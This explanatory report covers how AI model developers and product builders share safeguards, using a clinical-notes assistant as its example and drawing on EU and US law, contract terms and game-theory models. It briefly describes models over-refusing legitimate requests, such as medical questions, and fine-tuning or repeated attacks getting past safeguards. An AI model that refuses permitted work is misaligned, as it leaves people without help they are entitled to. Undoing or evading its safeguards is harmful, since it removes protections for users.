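# When to apply AI safeguards, and how model developers and product builders can divide the work

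## Who builds an AI product and when safeguards can be added

An artificial intelligence (AI) safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from a model or from a product that uses one. Many sources call it a "mitigation". Examples include removing weapons research from a model's training text and requiring a doctor to sign whatever the model drafts. Developers can add safeguards at almost any point from the collection of training text to the use of a finished product. Most AI products combine the work of several organisations, so usually no single organisation controls all of those points.

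The organisation that trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others is the upstream developer. If it also runs the model as a service, it is the provider. The organisation that builds a product on someone else's model, whether or not it changes the model, is the downstream developer or product builder. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The terms are relative, so a software firm can be downstream of a model developer and upstream of the hospital that buys its product. The researchers used more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations linked by this and other kinds of ties. The map is densest around 36 large model providers because the search began with them, and it misses private deals.

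A company might sell hospitals an assistant that drafts clinical notes. Its software records a consultation, converts the speech to text and passes the text to a large language model (a model that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it). The model produces a draft, which the doctor corrects and signs. The company wrote the software around the model but licensed the model from another firm. Products of this kind, often called AI scribes, are already in routine clinical use, according to *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*. Some hospitals build the product themselves. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes Note Buddy, which Singapore General Hospital developed on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

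### The stages, from training text to daily use

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, sorts safeguards into five groups in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025): capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and supporting ecosystem measures. The report covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and adds that some of the measures, including classifiers, may also be relevant to downstream developers. The groups describe what a safeguard does and correspond only roughly to the stages at which someone can apply it.

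Before training a model, the upstream developer can use software to remove documents on subjects such as weapons development from the training data. This is capability limitation, since it aims to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. A company that licenses the finished model cannot do it. Filtering is difficult because much scientific knowledge also has harmless uses. Text about pathogens could help an attacker, but it also helps a model with questions about vaccines and disease, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such text would severely degrade medical usefulness. A model may also piece together a dangerous ability from documents that look harmless individually.

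Pretraining is the first, long training run on general text. The developer can test the model's abilities and decide whether to continue training. This capability assessment triggers the five groups in the Forum's scheme but is not part of any of them. A model that crosses a set threshold needs safeguards, and the developer must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers. The upstream developer can show the model examples of refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. The Forum classes both methods as behavioural alignment. They change the model's behaviour but leave the dangerous knowledge in it, so rephrased requests can sometimes get round the training.

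Once the model runs as a service, the provider can add a classifier, a separate model or component that checks whether a request or an answer should go through. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several at once during a conversation, each to detect one type of harm. When a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse it, pass it to a human reviewer, or send it to a fallback, a different and usually less capable model. The provider can also set up a trusted-access scheme, which gives vetted customers the same model with looser safeguards. The Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens for vaccine work.

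Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The notes company might use a few thousand good clinical notes. (Note Buddy skips this stage.) A sensible safeguard is to run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning and look for anything that got worse. Both the company and a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service can do this, and the provider can also screen the training examples before accepting them.

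The builder controls the product's design. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* lists typical faults in AI-drafted notes: omitted negative findings that were relevant, details that nothing in the consultation supports, and events in the wrong order. A provider's misuse classifier would not block a fluent note with the wrong date. The doctor was in the room and can catch the error, so the builder's most useful safeguard may be a screen that requires the doctor to edit or approve a note before it is filed. The builder can also limit what the model may do, for example by letting it write drafts but not prescriptions.

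After release, the company and the hospital can keep audit logs and check a sample of notes for quality, which is better than waiting for complaints. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that went from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users. The volume of feedback fell as use became routine, and Yuksel concluded that the hospital needed automated monitoring as well as user feedback. The Forum's supporting ecosystem measures also matter at this stage, including sharing information about threats and giving outsiders a clear channel for reporting problems to the developer.

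The hospital receives the deployed system, which consists of the model and its filters, fallbacks and settings. This system can behave quite differently from the model alone.

### How the form of access changes who can act

The notes company can get its model in several ways. The simplest is to call the provider's hosted service over the internet through a programming interface (API). The model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can change the filters or the model for every customer at once.

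When a builder gets a model through a cloud reseller, the reseller can add safeguards too. Google's cloud business offers Anthropic's Claude models. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google adds its own classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material, separate from the filters that Anthropic ships with the models. It checks only images in requests, so a text-only notes assistant would never trigger it. If a product does send images, its software has to read the response message to detect a blocked request, because the status code is the one that normally means success. Resellers also sell optional filters. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Guardrails, which checks inputs and answers against policies that the customer writes and also works with models hosted elsewhere.

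With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone can download and run them. Yuksel's hospital did this with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, which let it keep patient data inside its own network. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall published weights or guarantee that users will install a corrected version. Builders inherit the model's flaws, and anyone with the skill to fine-tune it can remove its refusals.

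| Safeguard | Provider's hosted service | Cloud reseller | Open weights on the builder's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data, training refusals | Upstream developer | Upstream developer | Upstream developer, but later users can undo the refusals |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Provider; builder can add more | Upstream developer and reseller; builder can add more | Builder |
| Safety tests around fine-tuning | Provider (if it offers fine-tuning) and builder | Reseller (if it offers fine-tuning) and builder | Builder |
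| Doctor's approval, limits on actions | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Correcting a flaw in the model after release | Provider, for all customers | Upstream developer supplies the fix, reseller installs it | Upstream developer can publish a fix, builder must install it |

### The supply chain as a graph

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models these relationships as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point, or node, is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first was used to make the second. The first node is then a parent of the second. A node's ancestors are all the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to it. In one example, a healthcare app transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. The app developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model from one organisation on patient data from two hospitals, so the model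 and the hospitals' data are the app's parents.

The graph shows exactly what a builder does not know. Suppose the notes company can trace its ancestors in the graph only *m* steps back. With *m* = 1, it knows the model it licensed and the two hospital datasets, but not what went into the model. Hopkins and colleagues call the links among more distant ancestors hidden interactions. For instance, if one hospital's records were also in the pretraining text, the assistant might be overconfident on similar cases, and the company would have no reason to check. The hospital that buys the assistant is one step further away. *Berta* describes commercial scribes as opaque systems that often process clinical data on the vendor's infrastructure.

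Asking suppliers for information has limits, because errors can build up along a chain of models. Hopkins and colleagues studied a firm that must explain its model's decisions but cannot probe the models upstream, so it combines its own explanation with those from its suppliers. Each explanation is a linear approximation of how small changes in the input affect the output. For a straight chain of *d* models, they proved that the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most C^(*d*−1) times the error at the top of the chain, plus a term that also grows with *d*. C is a constant that depends on the models and on how noisy each estimate is, and if it is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the combined explanations were less accurate when chains were longer and when each model drew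 on more suppliers. The result covers only one numerical kind of explanation, so extending it to safety documents or test reports is an analogy. The effect is also mild for short chains. With one model developer and one builder, *d* is 2, so the bound multiplies the error by C only once.

Control is a separate problem from knowledge. A builder turns the parent components into its own through a step *h*, which for the notes company is fine-tuning. Each organisation has a limited range of choices for *h*. Hopkins and colleagues call control *m*-dispersed when the ancestors within *m* steps could change so that no available choice of *h* would restore the product's earlier behaviour. For example, the model developer might release an update that makes the assistant shorten medication lists, and no fine-tuning available to the notes company would bring the full lists back. Two teams inside a single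 firm would resolve the problem between them, but the notes company may have to find another supplier.

The definition requires only that one such change be possible, so meeting it shows that a builder is exposed, but not how often an ordinary update does lasting damage. The fine-tuning experiments are relevant to that question. In them, a downstream model could undo an upstream fairness constraint, but doing so made it worse at its other goals.

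### What safeguards cost, and the choice between early and late

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at ordinary tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Filtering its training data can have a similar effect. For example, a model trained on little text about pathogens may write a worse note for an infectious-disease clinic.

Over-refusal occurs when the model itself refuses requests it should have answered. The Forum gives legitimate medical questions as a typical example. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical shop that sells cleaning products and BB guns, but whose customer-service chatbot will not discuss either because the upstream developer considered those topics unsuitable.

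A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or diverts. It may look the same as over-refusal to the doctor, but over-refusal comes from the model's training, and a builder on a hosted service cannot simply switch it off. A classifier's false positives come from a separate component, and whoever runs it can adjust its threshold to reduce them, at the risk of letting more harmful requests through. Even a filter that wrongly stops one harmless request in a thousand would interrupt ten notes a day in a hospital group that writes ten thousand.

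Classifiers also add delay and expense. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier is easy to set up but slow and costly at volume. A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to build but is usually cheaper to run. A probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal calculations, is the cheapest option, though developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model. Builders on an ordinary hosted service have no access to those calculations, so usually only whoever runs the model can use a probe.

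An early safeguard reaches every product built on the model, but the developer cannot know what those products will be. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) says that initial developers can reduce risk across many downstream applications, but also that their models end up in fields they never considered. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some work is clearly better done once, since stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable at the level of the model than when each builder has to try it. A late safeguard can fit a product's particular use, but it protects only that product, and the people who apply it may lack information that the developer has. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand their own use best but may not know about failures that others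 upstream have found.

Suppose the upstream developer trains its model to avoid stating lethal doses of common drugs. That safeguard applies to every product built on the model, including the notes assistant, where a doctor treating an overdose needs the figure in the record. If the notes company adds the safeguard to its own product instead, it can make an exception for the doctor, but the safeguard won't cover a chatbot for teenagers built on the same model.

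The usual advice is to add safeguards at several stages. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recommends layers of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure need not lead to harm. One reason not to rely on a single layer is that attackers given ten tries got past the safeguards on models released up to mid-2025 about half the time. However, each layer can also add delay and block legitimate requests by mistake. A request from the notes assistant may have to pass the provider's classifier, a reseller's filter and the company's own check.

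## Deciding which side is responsible for each risk

Several organisations can each add safeguards to a product and still leave a risk unaddressed. The model developer may expect the notes company to deal with it, while the notes company assumes the model already handles it. The two sides can avoid this by naming a lead for each risk. The lead measures the risk, maintains the main safeguard and is responsible for failures. The other side usually has a smaller supporting task.

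### Five tests for choosing the lead

A sensible first question is which side can see how the model is used. A provider sees the requests and answers that pass through its service from many customers, but it seldom knows who is typing or what happens to the answers. A builder knows its users and what they are trying to do. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, explains in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that visibility also depends on where the model runs. A hosting service can monitor users directly if it runs the model for them, but not if it only offers the model for download, because people then run it on their own machines.

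The side that sees a problem needs some way to act on it, but often has none. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a builder with only API access may find a risk and be unable to reduce it.

An upstream safeguard also makes sense for a risk that is much the same across many products, but not for one that needs a different rule in each.

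Some harm is permanent. A doctor can correct a draft note, but nobody can recall instructions for making a pathogen. Safeguards against permanent harm have to work beforehand, and it makes sense for both the model developer and the product builder to have them, even if they duplicate some effort.

The last test is which side can fix a mistake with the least expense and disruption, including any harmless work that a safeguard blocks. Lawyers and economists call this party the cheapest cost avoider, an idea they associate with Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A builder may be able to change a note template in an afternoon, while an upstream developer might need months to retrain a model and could make it worse for other customers.

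When the tests give different results, the ability to act should come first, because making an organisation responsible does not reduce harm if it cannot act. If several organisations could act, visibility and cost are good reasons to prefer one, and the risk of permanent harm is a good reason to involve more than one.

### Four risks of the notes assistant

The table applies the tests to the clinical-notes assistant, assuming that the company uses a provider's hosted service.

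| Test | Weapons-related requests | Invented diagnoses | Leaked patient data | Emotional reliance by patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it? | Provider, across its customers | Doctor and builder | Whoever stores the data | Builder |
| Who can act on it? | Provider; builder can limit inputs | Builder; upstream developer can improve the model | Each organisation, in its own systems | Builder; upstream developer shapes the model's manner |
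| How many products share it? | Nearly all | Many, but the errors differ | All that handle personal data | Those that converse with the public |
| Can the harm be undone? | No | Usually, until someone acts on the note | No | Sometimes |
| What is the cheapest fix? | Provider's classifier | Builder's review screen | Sending and keeping less data | Builder's product design |
| Who leads? | Provider | Builder | Each organisation, for its own systems | Builder |

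People are unlikely to ask a notes assistant about weapons, but someone with a stolen login could do so through a free-text box. The provider can more easily notice similar questions arriving through several customers' products, and a small builder is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether a question about a pathogen is dangerous. The notes company can help by accepting only consultation recordings, checking that each account belongs to a clinician, and reporting attempted misuse to the provider. It should also report false positives, since an infectious-disease clinic will probably trigger the provider's classifier more often than other customers.

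This allocation changes with open weights because the notes company runs the model itself. The company can watch for misuse but the upstream developer can't, so the developer has to do its part before release. Partnership on AI relays a suggestion that developers hold open models to a higher standard in pre-release testing, because fewer safeguards are available afterwards.

The draft might invent a diagnosis, for example by recording diabetes as the patient's own condition when she said that her sister has it. The provider's machines process both the transcript and the draft, but nobody there compares them or has the patient's medical record. The notes company can link each statement in the draft to the passage that supports it, and highlight any statement without one. The doctor's signature is also a safeguard, but the company should not rely on it entirely, because a doctor who signs forty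 notes a day will miss some errors. The company can estimate how many by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings. The upstream developer is responsible for reporting how often the model adds unsupported details to summaries, and for reducing that rate in later versions.

Patient data can leak in several ways, so neither side should take the lead on all of them. An intruder might read the provider's logs. The notes company's software might file a note under the wrong patient. A model fine-tuned on real notes might repeat a name from one of them, so whoever chooses the examples should first remove identifying details. The two sides are most likely to overlook a wrong setting. For example, a provider might store requests for 30 days by default but let customers switch storage off, which protects patients only if the notes company does so.

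The assistant described so far does not talk to patients, but emotional reliance becomes a risk if the company adds a chat feature that explains notes to patients and answers their questions at night. Some patients may come to depend on it for comfort, or put off calling the clinic. The company can see when a patient has opened the chat every night for a month, and it can limit use, bring in a nurse or remove the chatbot's friendly persona. The model developer sees only separate requests if it receives the messages without patient identifiers. However, it influences how warm and agreeable the model is in every product, so it should test for answers that encourage dependence and share the results.

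### Rules for upstream developers, downstream developers or both

Companies can agree on an allocation like this, but either side can refuse, so policymakers have to decide whom the law should bind. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three options: regulating downstream developers directly, requiring upstream developers to guard against downstream risks, and adding no new regulation. They consider only downstream developers that modify a model, for instance by fine-tuning it or by building software that directs its reasoning.

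The main argument for regulating downstream developers is that they can undo what the law requires of upstream developers. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals cheaply, and sometimes by accident. Modifications can also make a model more capable. In research that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques studied improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If only upstream developers have duties, a regulator may be unable to stop a downstream developer that makes a model dangerous. Direct rules could require downstream developers to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified version and report incidents.

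The objections are mostly practical. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could not examine that many builders closely, and compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms. Builders may also lack the access they need to find or fix a problem. If every builder had to produce a full safety argument, there might not be enough experts to write or check them all.

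Regulating upstream developers keeps the number of regulated firms small. The law could require them to vet customers who want to fine-tune, monitor fine-tuning for dangerous data, and leave a safety margin for likely modifications. Many developers already do some of this. But the rules would be hard to apply to open models, and even on a closed service no developer can foresee every modification. A developer that fears punishment for its customers' actions may also forbid useful changes or keep chat logs longer than patients would like. Williams and colleagues add that a company could get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent may not do.

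Without new regulation, protection would depend on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Tort law can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, but it works only after someone has been harmed, and a patient would struggle to prove which company's carelessness caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance now and that any rules for upstream developers cover foreseeable modifications. They recommend adding rules for downstream developers later, if harm from modified models continues. These rules would apply only to a downstream developer who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards or has other reasons to think the risk has become unacceptable. That developer would have to register and show that the risk remains acceptable or that new safeguards control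 it.

This caution fits the evidence, since Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The case for downstream rules therefore rests largely on laboratory demonstrations. A rule for one side can also lead the other to do less, so a scheme that combines rules for both needs to state what each side is still responsible for.

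Partnership on AI's guidance for open models lists 15 measures and names the organisations that should carry out each one, with supporting organisations for some. It came out of an April 2024 workshop with the software-hosting company GitHub. Under the guidance, model providers filter the training data, with support from those who adapt the model. Adapters and application developers add safety measures for particular uses. Hosting services and application developers act against users who break the rules. The original developer has no leading role in that last task, which makes sense because it cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded the weights.

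The guidance is less helpful where it assigns the same task to several organisations. For example, it names both model providers and application developers as primary actors for monitoring misuse. Partnership on AI warns that responsibilities can be overlooked in a complex value chain, so two companies using its list would still need to divide shared tasks between them.

### What EU law requires

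The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both sides, with separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. The Act uses "provider" for the supplier of either one, so the notes company is the provider of an AI system even though it did not train the model.

Model developers must give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control over the model. Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists what builders should receive, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the formats it accepts, the technical requirements for integration and some information about training data. The list does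 not include safety test results, so builders that want them should ask for them in their contracts. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless their models pose systemic risk.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers a year later, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

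#### When a modifier becomes a model provider

A builder takes on a model provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment, with a presumption of significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion" and notes that it applies only to downstream companies. A builder that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification, so it does not have to document the whole model.

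The notes company would come nowhere near the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 5,000 notes of about 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. Then *D* is 15 million and *C* is about 9 × 10^18 operations. If the original training took 10^25 operations, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24, or roughly 370,000 times as much as the company used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

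The test is easy to apply, but compute is a poor measure of risk. Someone could remove a model's refusals with a training run as small as the notes company's and stay far below the threshold. The proposal by Williams and colleagues would cover that person if the original model was regulated, because coverage depends on whether the modifier knowingly weakened the safeguards. But regulators would have to establish what the modifier knew.

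#### When the product is high-risk

The stricter rules for builders apply to high-risk systems. Whether the notes assistant is high-risk depends partly on how the company describes it. Mayer Brown reports that, under draft Commission guidance from May 2026, a system's intended purpose comes from its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them. A tool that only drafts notes may fall outside the high-risk category. If the company advertises the assistant as suggesting diagnoses, it is more likely to be a medical device, and many medical devices that contain AI are high-risk.

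The Digital Omnibus amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed what a builder can demand in that case. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider, the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A medical builder should therefore check the usage policy for such a statement before starting work.

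Another amended provision requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and other components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the builder needs to comply. It has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. It exempts some free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, so it is unclear how a developer that releases its model's weights could sign agreements with everyone who downloads them. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

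The Omnibus also made breaches of both provisions punishable by fines, but it postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. They will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, a medical builder can't rely on those provisions and has to negotiate for this help.

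Some duties already apply whether or not a product is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, companies that launch a chatbot have had to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The notes company would have this duty if it launched a patient chat.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 shows how a law can cover several stages at once. It concerns AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. A company may not put a system on the market for that purpose, or release one without reasonable safeguards if it foreseeably produces such material. The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards from across a product's life, including data cleaning, refusal training, classifiers, usage restrictions and abuse detection. What counts as reasonable depends on the system and how the company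 distributes it, so a company that still controls its service can do more than one that has released the software openly. Businesses and others that use such a system, but don't supply it, break the ban only if they use it to produce the prohibited material.

The two sides may also answer to different regulators. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems that developers build on their own models. National authorities supervise most products built on another company's model, including the notes assistant. An investigation into an invented diagnosis could therefore begin with an authority that does not supervise the model's developer.

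### What US law requires

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's two-sided scheme. Three state laws on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) place their duties on the companies that train those models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model that states its intended uses and any general restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

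From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

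None of the three would apply to the notes company. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it uses the threshold amount of compute itself, so fine-tuning another developer's frontier model does not make it one. The law also defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Of the assistant's four risks, only the weapons-related requests could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. Builders still benefit indirectly, because they can read the published frameworks and reports before choosing a model.

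Older laws fill part of the gap. The federal health-privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to have a contract with any vendor that handles patient records for it. The vendor needs a similar contract with its own subcontractors. The model provider will normally have to sign one if it processes identifiable patient data for the notes company.

#### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Courts can also divide responsibility after an injury. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk with chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one and died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on language models. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the rulings decided only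 which claims could continue.

Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product under product-liability law where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The companies had asked her to dismiss the case, citing the constitutional protection of speech, but she declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

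Two of the rulings on Google matter for upstream developers. Google argued that Character.AI was a separate company's product, but the court let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because she had alleged that it was substantially involved in integrating its models into the app. The court also let her argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, because she had alleged that Google knew of the dangers and gave the company substantial help.

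The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether these claims were true. The rulings do not bind other courts, but they suggest that selling ordinary API access carries less legal risk than helping a customer design its product, since Garcia's component claim depended on Google's alleged involvement in the integration. They also suggest that the notes company could face a product-liability claim over a patient chat feature even if another company trained the model.

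### What the two sides should put in writing

A contract can settle in advance much of what the law leaves open. It should provide for testing as well as documents, because information can become less accurate as it passes down a supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues found this with explanations of a model's decisions.

The researchers used the example of a hiring tool that relies on other companies' models to process résumés and recommendation letters. In the simulation, each model passed an applicant's details to its suppliers' models and added their outputs to its own input. For 100 inputs in each of 50 trials, the researchers compared the supply-chain explanation, pieced together from each organisation's own explanation, with an end-to-end explanation from someone who could probe the whole system. Both explanations used LIME, a method that queries a model with slightly altered inputs.

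As chains grew, the supply-chain and end-to-end explanations pointed in increasingly different directions. The numerical gap between them also widened, except in the best cases, where it was very small. In the researchers' calculations, rejected applicants consistently had to change more to reverse the decision if they followed the supply-chain explanation than if they followed the end-to-end one.

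The simulation cannot show how much accuracy a real medical product would lose, but it does give builders a reason to test the assembled product instead of combining several suppliers' partial accounts. Testing can be expensive because a builder pays for each query to a supplier's model, and Hopkins and colleagues note that a single LIME explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. The notes company should therefore negotiate a testing allowance along with the price of normal use.

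The table lists what each side should put in writing, with the notes assistant as the example.

| Subject | From the upstream developer | From the notes company |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Whether its policy allows clinical notes, patient chat and use in a medical device | Who will use the product, and which uses it will block |
| Test results | The model version, test data and filters behind each result | Error rates on its own notes, before and after any fine-tuning |
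| Known limits | Failures already found, such as lost details in long transcripts | Failures that doctors report, with patient details removed |
| Settings | Defaults for data storage and filters, and which ones customers can change | The settings it has chosen, and who may change them |
| Incident contacts | A staffed contact, a response time and the incidents it will pass on | A contact at the company and one at each hospital |

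A test result is less useful when the test conditions differ from how the model will be used. If the developer tested the model with its filters on and the notes company is allowed to switch one off, the result may not describe what the hospital receives. A low error rate on news articles is also weak evidence that the model will be accurate on a conversation between a doctor and a frightened patient.

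An incident clause should specify who may act before the cause is known. If a hospital finds another patient's details in a note, the company may need to suspend the feature that night, before anyone knows whether its own software or the provider's service is at fault. The contract should allow this without penalty and require the provider to preserve the relevant logs. It should also state how much notice the company will get before the provider changes the model or its filters.

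A contract can also include an indemnity clause, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Williams and colleagues note that such a clause can shift the cost of liability in either direction. It should make each side pay for the risks assigned to it. If the provider alone controls how long patient data stays in its logs, the notes company should not have to pay when those logs leak.

A small builder may be unable to negotiate, because large providers often offer standard terms. It can still fill in the table from public documents and mark what is missing. If the provider will not say how often the model invents details in medical summaries, the builder can measure the rate itself before launch. The builder should not send patient data until it knows how long the provider stores requests.

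## How incentives lead one side to rely on the other

Even when each risk has a named lead, the developer and the builder may each spend less on it because they expect the other to do the work. Economists call this free-riding, and some have studied it in AI supply chains using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They disagree about whether a weak safety rule for builders can make products less safe.

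### A game with one developer and one builder

The earliest of these models, from *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), left safety out. In it, a developer and a builder agree how to share revenue before either invests. In the paper's example, the developer gets 80% of the revenue and brings the technology's performance to 21. The builder then raises it to 25, which earns revenue of 25, so the developer receives 20 and the builder 5. Some builders in the model add nothing and sell the technology as it is, and others stay out of the market.

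Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added safety and a regulator. The game runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, the finished product or both.
2. The two sides settle their shares of the revenue, unless something outside the game has already fixed them.
3. The upstream developer invests in the model.
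4. The builder starts from the level the developer reached and can add to it.

Either side can also withdraw. Safety is a single number that stands for any work that makes harm less likely or less severe. The full model covers performance as well, but a version with safety alone is enough to show the effect. If *s*₀ is the safety of the developer's model and *s*₁ the safety of the finished product, the payoffs are

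developer's payoff = δ × *r* × *s*₁ − *c*₀ × *s*₀²

builder's payoff = (1 − δ) × *r* × *s*₁ − *c*₁ × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two sides' costs. Each side's cost grows with the square of its investment, so doubling the investment quadruples the cost.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the two sides split the revenue equally. The developer can predict the builder's choice, so we solve the game starting with the builder. If the builder adds an amount *x*, it gains 0.5*x* in revenue and pays *x*², so its best choice is *x* = 0.25, however much the developer has invested. The developer therefore knows that each unit it invests will add a full unit to the finished product, and its best choice is also 0.25. With no rule, the product reaches 0.50 and each side earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25²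 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the finished product, which is below its current level of safety, and no floor for the developer. The developer can now invest nothing, because the builder must bring the product up to 0.49 on its own. The developer earns 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245 and has no costs. The builder earns 0.245 − 0.49² = 0.0049, which is still slightly better than leaving the market. The builder has nearly doubled its investment, from 0.25 to 0.49, but the product is less safe than it was before the rule.

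Without the floor, doing this would have reduced the developer's earnings to 0.125, and the builder would still have added only 0.25.

Safety falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, and most of the harm in this example is to the builder's profit. Lower floors can do more damage. Under the same formulas, a floor just above 0.375 cuts safety by about a quarter, and any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. The range is narrower when the developer's share of revenue is smaller. At a 20% share, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire.

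The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with quadratic costs, some floor will backfire whenever both performance and safety would receive some investment without a rule. This holds even if safety work makes performance more expensive, as with the alignment tax, provided the increase stays within a limit. However, they found that a floor cannot backfire if it is above the level the product would have reached anyway, or if it applies only to the upstream developer.

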